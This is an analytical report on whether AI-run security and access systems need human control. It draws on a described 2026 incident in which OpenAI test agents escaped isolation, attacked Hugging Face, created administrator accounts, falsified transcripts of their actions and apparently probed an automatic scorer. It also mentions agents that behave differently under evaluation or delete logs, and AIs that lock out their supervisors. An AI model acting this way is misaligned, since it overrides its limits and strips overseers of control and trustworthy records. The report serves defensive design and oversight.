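When software holds a traveller behind a gate or locks an employee out of her account, it coerces them, and they can reasonably expect someone to explain the decision and correct any mistake. The NSA lists accountability and the agents' privileges among five areas of risk from AI agents, according to TechInformed.

A person can be accountable for a system without approving every decision it makes. An airport could make one manager responsible for its gates, with the authority to release a passenger and a duty to explain what happened. The burden would be small compared with the harm this could prevent. If the manager couldn't override the system, though, the arrangement would achieve nothing and would invite the scapegoating that Ben Green warned about. The case for making someone answerable is also much weaker when the software acts against a machine,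 such as when a firewall rejects traffic from a hijacked webcam, because nobody needs a personal explanation each time.

### Software that controls its own supervision

The strongest argument for human control is that an AI that manages permissions, keeps logs or controls its own shutdown may control the tools people use to supervise it. This argument applies to only some security and access systems.

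Suppose a company lets one AI system manage staff accounts, store the security logs and control access to the console that engineers use to switch it off. At three in the morning, an engineer sees the AI suspending accounts for no good reason and logs in from home to stop it. Her login looks unusual, so the AI suspends her account too. The next day her manager tries to find out why, but the only record is the one the AI kept. An ordinary false alarm is enough to cause all of this, even if the AI has no hostile intent.

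Organisations have long avoided giving one person this much power. Under the principle of **separation of duties**, they divide sensitive work so that nobody can both misuse a power and hide the misuse. For example, the bookkeeper who pays a company's bills should not audit its accounts. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government catalogue of safeguards, calls for one group of staff to administer access and another to administer audits, so that a dishonest administrator would need an accomplice to hide any misuse.

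NIST wrote this safeguard about individuals and their roles, so applying it to AI extends it. But the next safeguard in the catalogue, least privilege, expressly limits both users and software processes to the access they need for their assigned tasks. An AI system that manages accounts has no obvious need to edit the record of its actions or suspend the accounts of people who can switch it off.

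Giving the two jobs to two copies of the same AI may not be enough. The copies could share a flaw. Separation of duties also depends on collusion being difficult, and an incident in 2026 gave a reason to doubt that it would be difficult.

### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents began communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents also gained administrator rights over some of OpenAI's research systems. According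 to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI staff later removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR thinks they did it mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work, after many received impossible tasks. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

The agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all small-scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be right if the agents made a transcript misleading without altering those logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. If OpenAI is right, the incident is modest evidence for keeping logs where an AI cannot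 alter them.

The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate to take over administrative tools while pursuing a goal as ordinary as passing a test. It can't show how often a commercial security product would behave this way, because the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI reports that, in later tests, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

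People were supervising the research systems, which complicates the case for human control. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff traced the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they took it offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem did not know how significant that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

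A rule requiring only a human on the loop might therefore have changed nothing. The supervisors could stop the agents, but the people making the decisions lacked important information and misjudged the danger.

The incident prompted several proposals, though not for weapons-style rules:

- OpenAI, as a developer, recommends several overlapping and independent controls. It warns that organisations should assume models may attack the control systems themselves.
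- METR's researchers want AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder.
- Security practitioners who advise the research firm IANS think OpenAI's report leaves open which standards, controls and governance structures the industry should adopt, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

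### Attacks that don't wait for approval

The most common objection to human control is that attacks move too fast for people to keep up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". OpenAI sells AI and so benefits if defenders use more of it, but the concern is reasonable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how quickly AI is improving at hacking. It gives models tasks with a known or estimated completion time for a human expert, and works out the length of task that each model completes 80 per cent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less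 than a threefold increase each year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

AISI also tested models on attacks against whole simulated networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model already had access when it began. AISI cautions that it can't tell from its evidence how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

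The results are also only indirect evidence about speed, because they measure how difficult a task AI can complete, in hours of an expert's time, not how long an attack takes. A model that can do 12 hours of an expert's work might need ten minutes or a whole day. The July incident took days. Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, ran commands on the company's servers on 11 July and expanded their access on 12 July. An hour's delay for approval would have mattered little on 27 June, when staff saw the first alert and decided not to stop the test. Other attacks may be much faster, and attackers who run many agents at once could exhaust a small team even if each attack is slow.

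Speed is a good reason to let software disconnect a suspicious computer before asking anyone, but it doesn't justify letting the software delete its logs or lock out the people who supervise it, because neither action stops an intruder.

### More alerts than people can read

Requiring people to review every alert would be a problem even if attacks were slow. Suppose a large company's software raises 10,000 alerts a day. Reading each one for a minute would take 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Long before their shifts ended, they would probably start approving alerts without thinking.

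METR's investigators had a similar problem even after the attack. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to examine. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as "often-unreliable".

This is a convincing objection to reviewing every alert, but most alerts don't lead to anything serious. The ambulance service might disconnect a dispatch computer a few times a year and give somebody new administrator rights a few times a week, and a person could review those decisions. Choosing which cases people see is harder, because the software could rate an important alert too low and hide it from them. The service can avoid some of these mistakes by listing its critical computers in advance, so that the AI doesn't have to judge which ones matter.

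### Can somebody undo it?

Most protective actions, unlike a lethal strike, can be reversed. An administrator can unblock an address or restore an account in seconds. NIST describes automatic lockouts after failed logins as usually temporary, because an attacker could otherwise shut staff out by deliberately entering wrong passwords. It also describes letting users who accidentally lock themselves out prove their identity another way. The guidance isn't entirely consistent, since NIST later says in the same passage that automatic unlocking after a set time is "generally not permitted", with exceptions for operational need.

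A brief lockout from an office account can be reversed, which is a strong argument against requiring human approval for it. That argument is less convincing when the harm happens before anyone can reverse the action. For example, restoring a dispatcher's computer after 20 minutes doesn't help a patient who needed an ambulance within the first five minutes.

The tools for reversing an action also have to keep working after the action is taken. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file within about 80 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly and receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows computers running Falcon was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level. AI that suspends accounts creates the same problem if it suspends everyone who can lift a suspension.

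### Attackers follow no such rule

Criminals and hostile states can use AI without restrictions, so a rule that makes defenders wait for human approval would seem to burden only the side that obeys the law. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of cooperating agents, and it calls for defenders to adopt more AI in response.

Attackers don't have to follow such rules, which puts defenders at a disadvantage when a rule slows down containment. But police officers also follow rules that burglars ignore, because the police have powers over people who have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a hospital's security software has power over nurses and patients, and a mistaken lockout harms them just as much whether or not attackers follow rules.

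Some controls hinder attackers more than defenders. An AI that can change every permission in a company is a very valuable target, because anyone who takes it over gets the same powers. Requiring a second person to approve new administrator accounts puts another obstacle in the intruder's way. This requirement barely slows defenders during an attack, when they mostly need to remove access quickly rather than grant it.

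### Is existing law enough?

Companies already have legal reasons to take care. Building codes require exits that people can open, some security laws require managers to oversee protective measures, and people harmed by carelessness may be able to sue for negligence. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court over its losses from the outage. A new rule could duplicate these duties or set requirements that soon become outdated as the technology changes. Courts can adapt negligence law gradually, and they may treat official guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do.

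This objection is largely right for exit doors. It is weaker for systems that disconnect equipment or refuse entry to people who urgently need it, where present law has larger gaps. Negligence cases also come after the harm, and an airline can afford to sue far more easily than an employee who has lost two days' pay because of a false alarm. Either would need evidence of what the software did and why. If the AI controls the only logs, the lawsuit depends on records kept by the system in dispute.

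### How far does the comparison with weapons hold?

The comparison with weapons is exact for an armed security system. If an AI-controlled gun turret waits to fire while a guard checks the video, an intruder may get further into a warehouse, but nobody is killed by mistake. The case for requiring a person to approve the shot is as strong as on a battlefield, and perhaps stronger, because private guards have less legal authority to use force than soldiers.

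The comparison is much weaker for doors and networks:

| Question | Offensive weapon | Door system | Network defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What if it waits? | Usually nobody dies by mistake | People may stay trapped, or an intruder may get in | An intruder may spread |
| What if it acts wrongly? | It may kill people immediately | It may trap people or keep out staff | It may cut off an essential service |
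| Can somebody undo the action? | No | Usually, if they act in time | Usually, if the tools for repair still work |
| How many decisions does it make? | Few | Often thousands a day | Up to millions a day |
| Can it lock out its supervisors? | Rarely | Yes, if it manages their badges | Yes, if it manages their accounts |

Holding fire is usually safe, except in last-resort missile defence, but doors and networks have no default that is generally safe. People may need a door unlocked to escape a fire, or locked to keep out an armed intruder in the corridor. A hospital under cyberattack may lose its patient records if it stays connected and its laboratory results if it disconnects. Making software wait for a person avoids neither danger and may allow the worse one.

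Human control may be more necessary for AI that manages its own supervisors' access than for weapons. A loitering munition can destroy the wrong target, but it can't cancel its commander's password or alter the record of its launch, as an AI running security systems might. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to resist tampering and unauthorised interference, but it has little on systems that administer the controls on themselves. The nuclear plant rule that a second operator must agree before anyone switches off a sensor is a much closer precedent.

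## What would a comparable rule say, and where would it fail?

If Directive 3000.09 were the template for a rule on AI-run security systems, three of its clauses would carry over with little change, four would need rewriting and three would fail. No government appears to have published such a rule. The draft in the table was written for this report, and its figures are illustrative. "Owner" means the organisation that runs the system.

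| Subject | Draft rule for security systems | What happens to the directive's clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Covers security software that can deny access, disconnect equipment or change permissions, if a mistake could endanger life, stop an essential service or lock out its supervisors | Fails: it excludes cyberspace capabilities and everything that is not a weapon |
| Classes of autonomy | The owner sorts each action the software has permission to take into one of five classes | Needs changing: it classifies whole weapons |
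| Review before deployment | The heads of operations and security and an independent engineer must all approve the software before purchase, and again before it may act alone | Needs changing: the reviewers and the timing don't fit |
| Exemptions | Software skips this review if all its actions fall in the two lowest classes | Fails: it would exempt most defensive software |
| Limits of time and area | Each automatic action has an expiry time, and the software may act against at most 20 devices or accounts an hour | Carries over, with reach across a network replacing geography |
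| Testing | The owner tests the software with planted attacks and false alarms, releases it in stages, and retests it when it gains a mode or permission | Carries over |
| Operator interface | The screen shows what the software did or proposes, the evidence, and how to undo the action; rejecting takes no more work than approving | Carries over |
| Stop function | One person can pause the software through an account, device and network connection that it does not control | Needs changing: clear "off" procedures are not enough |
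| Waiver | A named executive may suspend an approval requirement for 24 hours | Needs changing: it has no time limit |
| Reporting | The owner reports waivers, harmful mistakes and its reviewers' measured error rates to a regulator | Fails: the directive requires no reports to outsiders |

The draft covers conventional software as well as AI, because files written by engineers caused the CrowdStrike outage. The burden is limited because software whose only actions are minor and easy to reverse would not need the review. An example is a login page that locks an account for ten minutes after five wrong passwords.

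The directive's exemptions are the most misleading part to copy. They cover some defensive and non-lethal weapons, and software that disconnects a pump controller during a cyberattack resembles both. Nearly all security software is defensive, so an exemption for defence would leave little to review. The draft instead bases its exemption on the harm a mistake could do.

The review has to happen at different times because most hospitals and utilities buy finished products. Before purchase, the owner can still choose another supplier or negotiate. CISA and its partner agencies advise infrastructure companies to specify in the contract when they can disable AI features, and to keep control over turning them off. The reviewers should also be independent of the supplier. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets a precedent by allowing only government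 employees and serving military personnel on the working group that supports its senior reviewers.

The testing clause transfers well because the directive already provides for extra tests when a change creates a new "operating state". Moving a product from report-only mode to blocking would be such a change, even if nobody altered the code. But tests before release may not be enough. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies published in May 2026, warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The owner would therefore also need to check samples of the software's ordinary work.

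Time limits are harder to apply to security systems than to weapons. A weapon that reaches its limits can usually end the engagement safely, but ending a laptop's isolation might reconnect an infected computer. For each action, the owner would have to decide beforehand what happens if nobody responds. A suspended account might reopen after four hours if the employee provides a second proof of identity, while an isolated laptop stays offline. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but this doesn't settle what should happen if nobody answers, such as whether a door should stay locked.

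The requirement to report has to come from outside the directive, as it did when Congress added reporting duties by statute. Without reports, outsiders can't tell whether a review is strict, lenient or unused.

### Five classes of action

The owner would sort actions by how easily staff can reverse them, how many people or devices they affect, and whether they threaten life. Each action would go in the strictest class that any of these criteria requires.

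| Class | Which actions | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic action | Staff can reverse it in minutes; it affects one device, account or address; it does not threaten life | Blocking an outside address; asking a user for a second proof of identity |
| Action with later review | Staff can reverse it within hours; it affects only a few people; it does not threaten life | Isolating an office laptop; suspending an ordinary employee's account |
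| Prior approval | Staff can't reverse it quickly, or it affects a whole department or site; it does not threaten life | Disconnecting the billing system; closing an office to all staff |
| Two-person approval | It could endanger life or seriously weaken protection | Cutting off a pump network; creating an administrator account; switching off a group of alarms |
| Prohibition | It removes people's control over the software, traps them or uses a weapon against them | Changing its own permissions; editing its own logs; suspending accounts that can stop it; locking an exit; firing a gun |

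The prohibition applies to the AI. A guard might still lawfully fire a gun, and an administrator might still delete old logs, but the AI could do neither, even with approval.

The fourth class needs an exception for actions that lead to a state engineers already know to be safe. Releasing the exit doors when a fire alarm sounds affects people's lives, but requiring two signatures first would be absurd. The exception should not cover every action that *might* save a life, because the supplier of almost any security product could claim that its product's actions meet that test.

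Two-person approval is expensive to staff. Nuclear plants, for example, keep two alarm stations occupied all week. A small utility could keep two people on call instead, but they might take 15 minutes to answer at night, so the owner should also have a smaller emergency measure that one person can order.

The agencies' May guidance comes closest to these classes. It recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that several AI agents agree before a moderate-stakes action, and that a person also approve a high-stakes one. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

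The draft differs from the guidance on moderate-stakes actions by asking a person to review them afterwards. Agents built on the same model may share a mistake, and ASD's ACSC itself describes how one agent's invented output can spread when others accept it as true. Agreement among different models could still be a useful extra check, but it would not give the owner an independent count of wrongful lockouts.

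The draft is also stricter about logs. The guidance would require a person to approve a request to delete them. In one of the guidance's examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A tired approver might miss the second half of that request, so it seems safer not to give the agent permission to delete logs at all.

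The guidance is stricter than the draft in saying that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would stop a hospital from letting an agent suspend doctors' accounts. But the approval steps for high-stakes actions would be pointless if nobody gave agents such work. The agencies probably want most organisations to keep to low-risk tasks until standards mature, and any that go further to have safeguards in place.

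Another US effort, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is still a preliminary draft. It covers managing the cybersecurity risks of AI and using AI for defence. According to The National Law Review, it emphasises human oversight of actions that involve AI, and implies that companies should add human-in-the-loop controls to AI-assisted tools. NIST is also preparing more detailed sets of controls for AI systems. If these eventually specify which actions need a person, a regulator could refer to them instead of maintaining its own list.

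### An invented water utility

In a hypothetical example, a utility's security software raises 2,000 alerts a day. Reviewing each one for six minutes would take 200 staff-hours, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. If staff only had to approve the 20 actions with the most serious consequences, this would take two hours at the same rate.

Those two hours don't include the later reviews. If the software also isolated laptops or suspended accounts 100 times a day, and each case took three minutes to check, the reviews would add five hours. One person could still manage the total, at least on a quiet day.

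To decide which actions should wait, the utility can compare the cost of delay with the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real. Let *L* be the loss that immediate action prevents, compared with acting after a review, and let *C* be the cost of a wrong action. If the review is perfect, it prevents every wrong action but loses *L* whenever the attack is real. The software should therefore act at once when

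*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose that nine in ten of the alarms behind these actions are real, so *p* = 0.9:

| | Isolating a laptop | Cutting off the pump network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss prevented by acting at once (*L*) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a wrong action (*C*) | $500 | $5 million |
| Expected cost of waiting (*pL*) | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| Expected cost of acting wrongly, (1 − *p*)*C* | $50 | $500,000 |
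| Better choice if review is perfect | Act at once | Review first |
| Smallest *p* that justifies acting at once | 2.4% | 96.2% |

The last row follows from rearranging the formula to *p* > *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*). The laptop result barely depends on how accurate the software is. The pump result depends on whether the alarm is 90 or 97 per cent likely to be correct, a difference that few owners could measure for a rare kind of attack. The utility should therefore put the pump action in an approval class beforehand, and not let the software skip approval when it reports high confidence.

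Reviewers make mistakes. If they catch only a fraction *r* of the false alarms, review saves *r*(1 − *p*)*C*. Reviewers who miss 80 per cent of false alarms have an *r* of 0.2, so reviewing the pump action saves only $100,000. The delay costs $180,000, so review is no longer worthwhile. Reviewers must catch at least 36 per cent of false alarms to break even.

The formula compares acting at once with acting after a review. Both could be worse than leaving the pumps connected, so this doesn't show that the software should disconnect them by itself. If the reviewers perform that poorly, the utility should improve the review or take a smaller step, such as blocking remote access while operators run the pumps by hand.

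The result also depends on several assumptions:

- **The utility knows *p*.** As with the Patriot missile system, software that sounds accurate can have a low *p* when real attacks are rare, so CISA and its partners advise owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. If software flagged 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless events, and one event in 1,000 was an attack, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. That is still enough to justify isolating a laptop, but nowhere near enough for the pumps.
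- **Review loses all of *L*.** If an on-call engineer answered quickly enough to lose only a tenth of it, the expected cost of waiting would fall to $18,000. Even reviewers who caught only 20 per cent of false alarms would then be worth having.
- **Reviewers approve every response to a real attack, and their time costs nothing.** Six minutes of someone's time hardly matters beside these sums. A reviewer who wrongly refused to act could matter a great deal.
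- **Money measures all the harm.** Firefighters might find no water in the hydrants, which is why the pump action would need two people's approval whatever the formula recommended.
- **Attackers don't exploit the rule.** If they knew that the software would cut off the pumps, they could imitate an intrusion and make the utility do the damage itself. The more drastic the automatic response, the more attractive this trick becomes.

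### Approvers who always approve

A rule can require a person's approval without ensuring that the person uses judgment. At the utility, nine of every ten alarms that reach the approver are real, so someone who always clicks "approve" is right 90 per cent of the time. The records would look fine until a false alarm led to an unnecessary pump shutdown.

The interface clause helps a little, especially if the approver can check evidence the AI didn't produce, such as pressure readings from the pumps. But the rule also needs planted tests, like those airports give their X-ray screeners. The utility could add one invented false alarm to each working day's cases, which would give it 50 results in ten weeks. A safeguard would block the action if someone approved it.

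If reviewers caught 25 of the 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 36 to 64 per cent, which is barely enough evidence that they beat the break-even rate for the pump action. A utility would need many more tests to judge a reviewer only slightly above that rate. The measurement is useful but not conclusive, because reviewers may learn to recognise the tests and may behave differently in a crisis than in routine cases.

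### Actions in the wrong class

The same action can have different consequences at different times. Suppose the pump operators' main console fails and a technician runs the pumps from a laptop for the afternoon. The security software's inventory still lists the machine as an office laptop, so the software isolates it without human approval, and the technician loses control of the pumps. A list of critical machines prevents this only if staff keep it up to date, and a busy technician may easily forget to add the laptop.

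Classifying requests would be a mistake for a similar reason. In the agencies' example, the request to install a patch sounded harmless, but the agent also deleted logs. The owner should check each command just before the software runs it.

Many small actions can also add up to a large one. Under the draft's limit of 20 devices an hour, the software could still isolate 480 in a day, enough to disconnect every laptop at a medium-sized utility. A daily limit would prevent that, but it would also make ransomware harder to contain. Ransomware can spread to hundreds of computers in minutes, and the software would have to stop containing it once it reached the limit.

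Owners have a reason to choose the lenient class, since every approval takes up their time. A regulator could reduce this incentive by publishing default classes for common actions and requiring a written reason for any lower one. The six agencies' three criteria would be a sensible basis, but "likelihood" needs care because a company with no experience of the software might predict that mistakes will be rare and so move a dangerous action into a lower class.

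### Emergencies that never end

A ransomware outbreak would be a good reason to lift the hourly limit. But attackers probe large networks every day, so an executive could nearly always find grounds to declare an emergency. If the utility renewed a 24-hour waiver every morning for a month, it would in effect repeal the rule.

The draft could require someone outside the security team to approve any renewal, and it could limit each waiver to one kind of action. It should allow no waiver for the prohibited actions, because losing control of the software would be especially dangerous during an attack.

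Frequent waivers can result from a badly set limit as well as from a careless owner. If a utility asked for five in a year because the limit kept stopping the software from containing real attacks, the limit would probably be too low, and the regulator should then raise it. A very strict waiver clause could also lead staff to bypass the controls without telling anyone. The owner could avoid some waivers by approving emergency plans beforehand, for instance one that lets the software isolate every office laptop during an outbreak but never the pump consoles.

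### A stop button behind the wrong login

A stop function fails if it depends on the system it has to stop. For example, an engineer couldn't use it if the AI had suspended the account she needed. Exempting her account from suspension helps only if the AI can't remove the exemption. A more reliable design would give her a dedicated device with its own credentials and network connection, and the AI would have no permission to change any of them.

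The design also has to specify what happens to existing blocks when the software is stopped. If they were all released, an intruder would get back in, but if they all stayed, a wrongly isolated pump console would stay offline. The draft could require a stop to prevent new actions but keep existing blocks, and give the engineer a separate way to release them one at a time.

An attacker who stole the device could also use the stop function to switch off the utility's defences. The nuclear plant rule would require a second person to agree before anyone weakened protection like this. But the second person might be asleep while the software was cutting off the pumps. A compromise would let one engineer pause the AI for 15 minutes. The pause would automatically alert a colleague, who would have to agree to extend it. A fast attack could still do damage in 15 minutes without automatic defence, so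 the utility would need someone ready to take over by hand.

The utility should test the whole arrangement at night, with the ordinary login system switched off and only the on-call staff available, because a test during office hours with every account working would miss the most important failures.
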